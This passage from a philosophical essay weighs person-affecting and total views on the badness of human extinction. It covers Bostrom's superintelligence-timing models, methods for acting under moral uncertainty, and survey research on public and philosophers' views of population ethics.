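He also sketches a complete wide theory for choices between two options. We add up three things: the effect on people who exist either way; the difference in welfare between the people who exist only in one outcome and an equal number who exist only in the other; and the welfare of any surplus people, but only if their lives would be bad on the whole. When outcomes are uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected welfare. In the example of a trillion future people, everyone not yet born is surplus, and their lives are good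 on the whole if the other 99% are happy. They therefore add nothing, and extinction is worse by the 320 billion units that existing people would lose. For extinction itself, this theory has the same implication as the presentist view.

Person-affecting views differ on how much it matters which future we get if we survive. Suppose one way of developing AI leads to a trillion people at welfare level 5, and another leads to a trillion different people at level 50. On a presentist view, these futures are equally good unless they differ in how they affect people alive now. On Thomas's wide theory, the second is better by 45 trillion units, far more than the loss from everyone now alive being killed. Thomas emphasizes that a great many views, including narrow ones, support efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less severe. A person-affecting theorist who counts future people might therefore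 care more about preventing a terrible future than about preventing extinction.

### Survival as the better outcome

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, answers the objection as a claim about which outcomes are better, rather than about what we may do:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | – | – |
| H | 5 | 1 | 1 |
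| I | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Outcome H differs from outcome G only by adding people with good lives, so if adding such people is neutral, G is not better than H. Outcome I is better than H, because the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. G therefore can't be better than outcome I, even though outcome I adds somebody with a bad life. So a future in which some people have bad lives need not be worse than no future.

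This works because neutrality is "greedy", as Broome put it. But Mogensen warns that neutrality could also absorb any further value in continued survival, leaving survival no better than extinction.

Mogensen lists Johann Frick among the philosophers who defend one such further value: they hold that humanity itself is worth conserving, as other existing things of value are. This reason to prevent extinction doesn't depend on how many happy people there will be, so it is compatible with the Asymmetry. However, it is not a person-affecting reason. Mogensen's warning applies to it if we treat conserving humanity as one more good to add to the value of an outcome, but the warning seems less of a problem if we treat it only as a reason for action.

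### The argument for speed

People alive today could also gain from AI. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and sufficiently advanced AI might prevent most of these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than we are, would be best for existing people. He calls his perspective person-affecting, though in the terms used here it is presentist. He compares launching to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

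His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, everyone's annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, or when x is below about 97%. If a successful launch would give us only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold is about 33%.

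Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later, when it may be safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r while we wait. Meanwhile people die at rate m₀, or 1/40 a year, which drops to m₁, or 1/1,400, after a successful launch. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

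or zero if this is negative. In effect, we should wait as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk by more than the chance of dying that year and missing out. The formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
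| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, there is usually little point in waiting, and if it is very fast, we don't need to wait long. In the model, it can be best to stop waiting while the risk is still high. When the risk falls by 10% a year, for example, that point comes once the chance that AI kills everyone is down to 19%.

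Bostrom then relaxes some of his assumptions. Discounting future years makes the distant benefits of AI less important, and so usually favours waiting. In the simplest model, a 3% annual discount rate lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 72%, and if the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Risk aversion lengthens the best delays somewhat, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

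Bostrom's practical conclusion comes from a model in which the pace of safety work varies. Before anyone has built AI capable enough to deploy as superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to speed up their own work. He therefore expects rapid safety progress for a year or so, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach this capability quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This requires someone to be able to wait at that stage, and Bostrom notes that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

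None of this is an argument against spending on safety. If surviving the launch means living for 1,400 years instead of 40, a given reduction in the risk saves 35 times as many years of life. Making AI safer conflicts with launching it sooner only if the safety work delays the launch.

### How far to trust the models

The models make waiting look more harmful than it is. A constant annual death rate of 1/40 (2.5%) gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8% of the population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a 20% initial risk falling by 10% a year, using 0.8% instead of 2.5% lengthens the best delay from eight months to eleven years. The best delay lies somewhere in between, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

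Much also depends on the 1,400-year figure. Superintelligence might not defeat ageing, or might not do so for everyone, and an AI that kept people alive in wretched conditions could be worse for them than death. Medicine might also extend our lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom recognizes would make waiting much less dangerous. He says that if we knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a fifty-year delay would carry a lower risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

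Bostrom leaves future generations to later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His doubts about a pause are partly practical, because a pause might drive development into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers are inadequate, given how policymakers might use the paper. He objects that Bostrom measures what is good for people almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives, though most people also want other things. He guesses that if people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to a thousand, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%.

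Bostrom considers people's concern for others alive today. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. No opposing wish similarly offsets the wish that humanity continue. Many people hope to have descendants, or work on things they expect to outlast them, and extinction would defeat these hopes. If a person's life goes worse when such hopes fail, even presentists have to count them, because they belong to people alive now. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a narrow account of welfare as well as on ignoring future people.

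Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's analysis partly supports this worry, because he accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. A gamble that raises average life expectancy can still be bad for a healthy 20-year-old, who is likely to live long enough to wait for a safer launch.

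## Acting under uncertainty between the views, and what people believe

The total view makes preventing extinction far more valuable than a presentist view does, and philosophers have not settled which is right. Anyone deciding now where to give money, or how fast to develop AI, must choose under that uncertainty. One policy is to act on whichever view seems most likely. Greaves and Ord (2017) give several reasons against this in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. If we spread our confidence over many theories, we might have only 10% confidence in the most likely one, and acting on it could mean choosing an option that we are 90% sure is much worse than another. We would have no reason to find out what the other theories imply. The policy also depends on how we count theories, since splitting the most likely theory into two variants could put a different theory ahead.

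They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) also defends this approach. We work out how good each option is on each view, multiply by our credence in that view, and add up the results. A view that is probably false can therefore affect what we should do if enough is at stake, just as people insure their houses even though they will probably never claim.

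### A worked example

Suppose option X saves 1,000 existing people and option Y cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, Y saves 800 existing lives in expectation. If humanity's survival would lead to a trillion future people, Y also adds 100,000 future lives in expectation.

| Option | Value on a presentist view | Value on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 1,000 |
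| Y | 800 | 100,800 |

Let p be our credence in the total view and 1 − p our credence in the presentist view. X has an expected value of 1,000 and Y has an expected value of 800 + 100,000p, so Y is better if p is above 0.2%. Even someone who is 99% sure that future lives don't count should choose Y. This assumes that a future life is worth as much as an existing life saved. If it were worth only a tenth as much, the threshold would still be only 2%.

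Greaves and Ord prove a more general result about choosing between a safe option and a risky one that makes the present generation slightly better off but might cause extinction. On the total view, the advantage of the safe option keeps growing with the possible future population, while on a presentist view the advantage of the risky option is never more than the benefit to people alive now. So for any nonzero credence in the total view, the safe option wins if the future population is large enough. They call this "overpowering" and think it could happen with realistic numbers. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, and that giving up 0.1% of everyone's present welfare would cut extinction risk by one in 100,000. The case for the sacrifice on the total view is then 99 times as strong as the case against it on a person-affecting view,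 so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough for the safe option to win.

Greaves and Ord's proof leaves out most of the theories that person-affecting philosophers have developed. It excludes theories with cyclic or incomplete rankings, including Temkin's and Bader's, because Greaves and Ord have little idea how to incorporate them. On Bader's view, populations of different sizes are incomparable, so there is no number for how much better survival is than extinction that we could multiply by our credence in his view.

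They also doubt that any plausible theory would favour the risky option more and more strongly as the future grows. But theories built around the Asymmetry can do this, and Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that the total view is not the only one with unbounded stakes. Suppose 1% of future people will be at welfare level −50 and the rest at 40. For each future person, Meacham's harm minimization counts an average of 0.5 units against survival, and the total view counts 39.1 units in favour. That ratio stays at about 78 to 1 however large the population is. The total view therefore prevails in a very large future only if our credence in it is at least 1/78 of our credence in harm minimization. This threshold is low, but it rises to about 70% of our credence in harm minimization if a quarter of future people will be at −50.

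### Objections to weighing the views

The example assumed that saving an existing person is worth the same on both views, but the presentist ranking doesn't guarantee this. If we multiply all the presentist values by 1,000, the ranking stays the same, but the credence at which Y wins rises from 0.2% to 67%. Some philosophers conclude that we can't compare values across theories at all. Greaves and Ord reply that, in this case, the two theories seem to share an account of what is good for people and differ only in which people count. It is then natural to give a benefit to an existing person the same value on both. This seems right for a presentist but less convincing for someone like Frick, who denies that well-being is something to promote.

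Another solution is to give each view an equal range, with its best option scoring 1 and its worst 0. On the presentist view X scores 1 and Y scores 0, and on the total view the scores are reversed. At 90% credence in the presentist view, X has an expected score of 0.9 and Y has 0.1. But with only two options, this method always follows the more likely view, however much is at stake.

We could instead measure the range from certain extinction to certain survival, which is 8 billion lives on the presentist view and 1.008 trillion on the total view. Y is then the better choice once credence in the total view passes about 20%. So the threshold can be 0.2%, 20% or 50%, depending on a choice of scale that neither view determines. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a related method, variance voting, which equalizes the spread of each theory's values instead of the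 distance between the extremes. With this method, too, we have to choose which options to include.

People also object that expected value lets the view with the highest stakes dominate. In Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger offers you any amount of utility you like in return for your wallet. If you think there is any chance that he can deliver, you can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Greaves and Ord accept that this seems wrong, but they think extinction risk is more like insurance, since an honest enquirer should probably give the total view at least 1% credence. This is a good reply, because a rule that ignored credences below one in a million would stop the mugger without affecting the total view. But even with that rule, for any excellent population, expected value would favour some vast population of barely worthwhile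 lives over it, even for someone who is 99% sure that the total view is false. Greaves and Ord allow that one might reasonably reject the method for such reasons.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested a moral parliament instead, in which each view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it and the delegates bargain over what we do. Suppose 90 of 100 delegates are presentists, and there are 100 grants that can each buy either X or Y. If the delegates divide the grants in proportion to their seats, ten go to Y. By presentist standards this sacrifices 2,000 of a possible 100,000 lives, while by the standards of the total view it gains almost a million. But some decisions can't be divided, and the presentists would win all of those under a simple majority vote. The outcome then depends on the bargaining rules and on what the minority can offer in exchange.

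### Speeding up or delaying AI

The launch of superintelligence is a decision of this kind. Bostrom's timing models consider only people alive now, but we can add the total view to a simpler version. Suppose that a successful launch would prevent all 62 million deaths that now occur each year, so a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. Suppose also that the delay would make the launch safer, and that a trillion future lives depend on our survival.

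| Cut in extinction risk from a year's delay (percentage points) | Existing lives saved | Future lives added | Credence in the total view that favours delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 million | 100 million | above 61% |
| 0.1 | 8 million | 1 billion | above 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 40 million | 5 billion | above 0.44% |
| 1 | 80 million | 10 billion | any |

If the delay cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 points, both views favour it, so we don't need to weigh them against each other. The choice of method matters most when the cut is slightly smaller than that. In the third row, someone with 90% credence in the presentist view should delay if a life counts equally on both views. If the two views are instead given equal ranges of value, that person should launch now, whether we measure the ranges over the two options or from extinction to survival.

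It may be easier to look for work that several views support. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) concede in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on one's moral view. But they argue that people drawn to person-affecting views should still try to ensure that advanced AI has the right values, because such systems could shape the future for a very long time. That reason applies on a wide view such as Thomas's, but not on a presentist one.

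### What the public believes

Most of these methods need a credence in each view, and what other people find plausible might help us set those credences. Experiments have not supported Broome's view that neutrality about adding people is our most common intuition about population. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so participants judged the benefit and the harm to be about equally large.

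A second study, with 369 people, produced the same pattern. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already held ten billion people. Adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 in the empty world and 3.14 in the populated one. The researchers recruited both samples online and did not pre-register either study.

These averages count against neutrality as the typical view, but they don't show how many people hold it, since an average of 4.74 could include many answers of 4. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, suspects that when people answer, they think about the new person's parents and society as well as the person. Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, has only "weak confidence" in its conclusion, according to *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*. He expects people's answers to change with the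 available options, as they should under option-set dependent theories.

The Asymmetry also concerns what we must do, and this question was about which world is better. The economist Dean Spears came closer to testing this by asking whether a couple deciding whether to have another child should consider how happy or miserable the child would be. Caviola and colleagues report that nearly 75% of respondents thought both were relevant, and just 15% thought only misery was. But someone can think, as Thomas does, that a child's happiness helps to justify having the child without requiring anyone to do so.

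People don't seem to hold the total view either. When Caviola and colleagues asked 402 Americans to choose between happy civilizations, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. The median ideal population was 1.5 million. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages, though some participants worried about crowding anyway. People also became more cautious when asked about creating a whole world. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding by the same researchers that people would press a button to create a world only if it had about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one.

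On extinction itself, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a thought experiment of Parfit's. They compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100%. Choosing the second means finding extinction uniquely bad. The researchers asked 1,251 British people and 855 Americans, and varied the question between groups:

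| Version of the question | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A wonderful future if we survive | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, the figure was 37% without a prompt and 77% in the version that described a wonderful future. Most people's first reaction therefore fits a view that counts deaths, but many change their minds when they think about what would follow. They may do so without coming to value additional happy people, because that version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone could regret that loss while remaining neutral about creating people.

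Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed Americans and Chinese people between 2022 and 2024. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The median respondent put its probability at 5% in the US and 15% in China. But American respondents typically thought the risk would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority, and Chinese respondents typically said 40%. In an experiment with 568 Americans, a short course in expected value did not raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction.

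### What philosophers believe

There is less evidence about what philosophers believe. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* says that most "seem to agree" with Parfit that the Repugnant Conclusion is unacceptable, but this is an impression, not a count. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement with 29 signatories, holds that a theory can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion. It neither endorses the conclusion nor says that avoiding it is undesirable. The signatories, who include Broome, Greaves, MacAskill and several economists, chose to sign, so the statement doesn't show what most philosophers think. Neither source measures support for person-affecting views.

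The signatories reach their position by different routes. Some draw on Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), where he argues that several biases may distort our intuition. For example, we are bad at grasping very large numbers and may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Another route starts from a person-affecting view. On such a view, there may be nothing wrong with creating a huge population with barely worthwhile lives instead of a smaller, happier one made up of different people, if no one in the huge population could have had a better life. Rejecting the total view therefore does not guarantee avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

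### What these beliefs can settle

Some popular judgments conflict, so they can't all be true. A poll might find a majority for each of the three pairwise judgments in the mere addition paradox, but we would still have to give one up or accept option-set dependence. Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, which hardly anyone would defend as a principle. Participants gave total welfare more weight when prompted to reflect. That is weak evidence for the total view at best, because a few minutes of thought won't uncover problems that philosophers have worked on for decades.

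The surveys undermine one argument for neutrality, that it is common sense and so the burden of proof is on its critics. They also make it harder to justify near-certainty that future happy lives don't matter. This matters if we use expected value on a common scale, because a presentist would then have to be more than 99.8% confident in their view to choose X in the first example.

Public opinion also affects what a government may do on its citizens' behalf. Greaves and Ord note that their approach could extend to groups whose members disagree. But a democracy doesn't give extra votes to people who believe that trillions of lives are at stake, so it has more reason than an individual to resist a rule that lets the view with the highest stakes prevail.

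A government may not need a rule for handling uncertainty between these views to justify spending more on preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American in a sample of 185 wanted to devote 11% of global income to reducing extinction risk and guessed that the current figure was 2%. When asked about extinction on its own, 62.7% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. These online samples are small, but they suggest that voters would support much more spending on preventing extinction, though perhaps not if it meant cutting healthcare.
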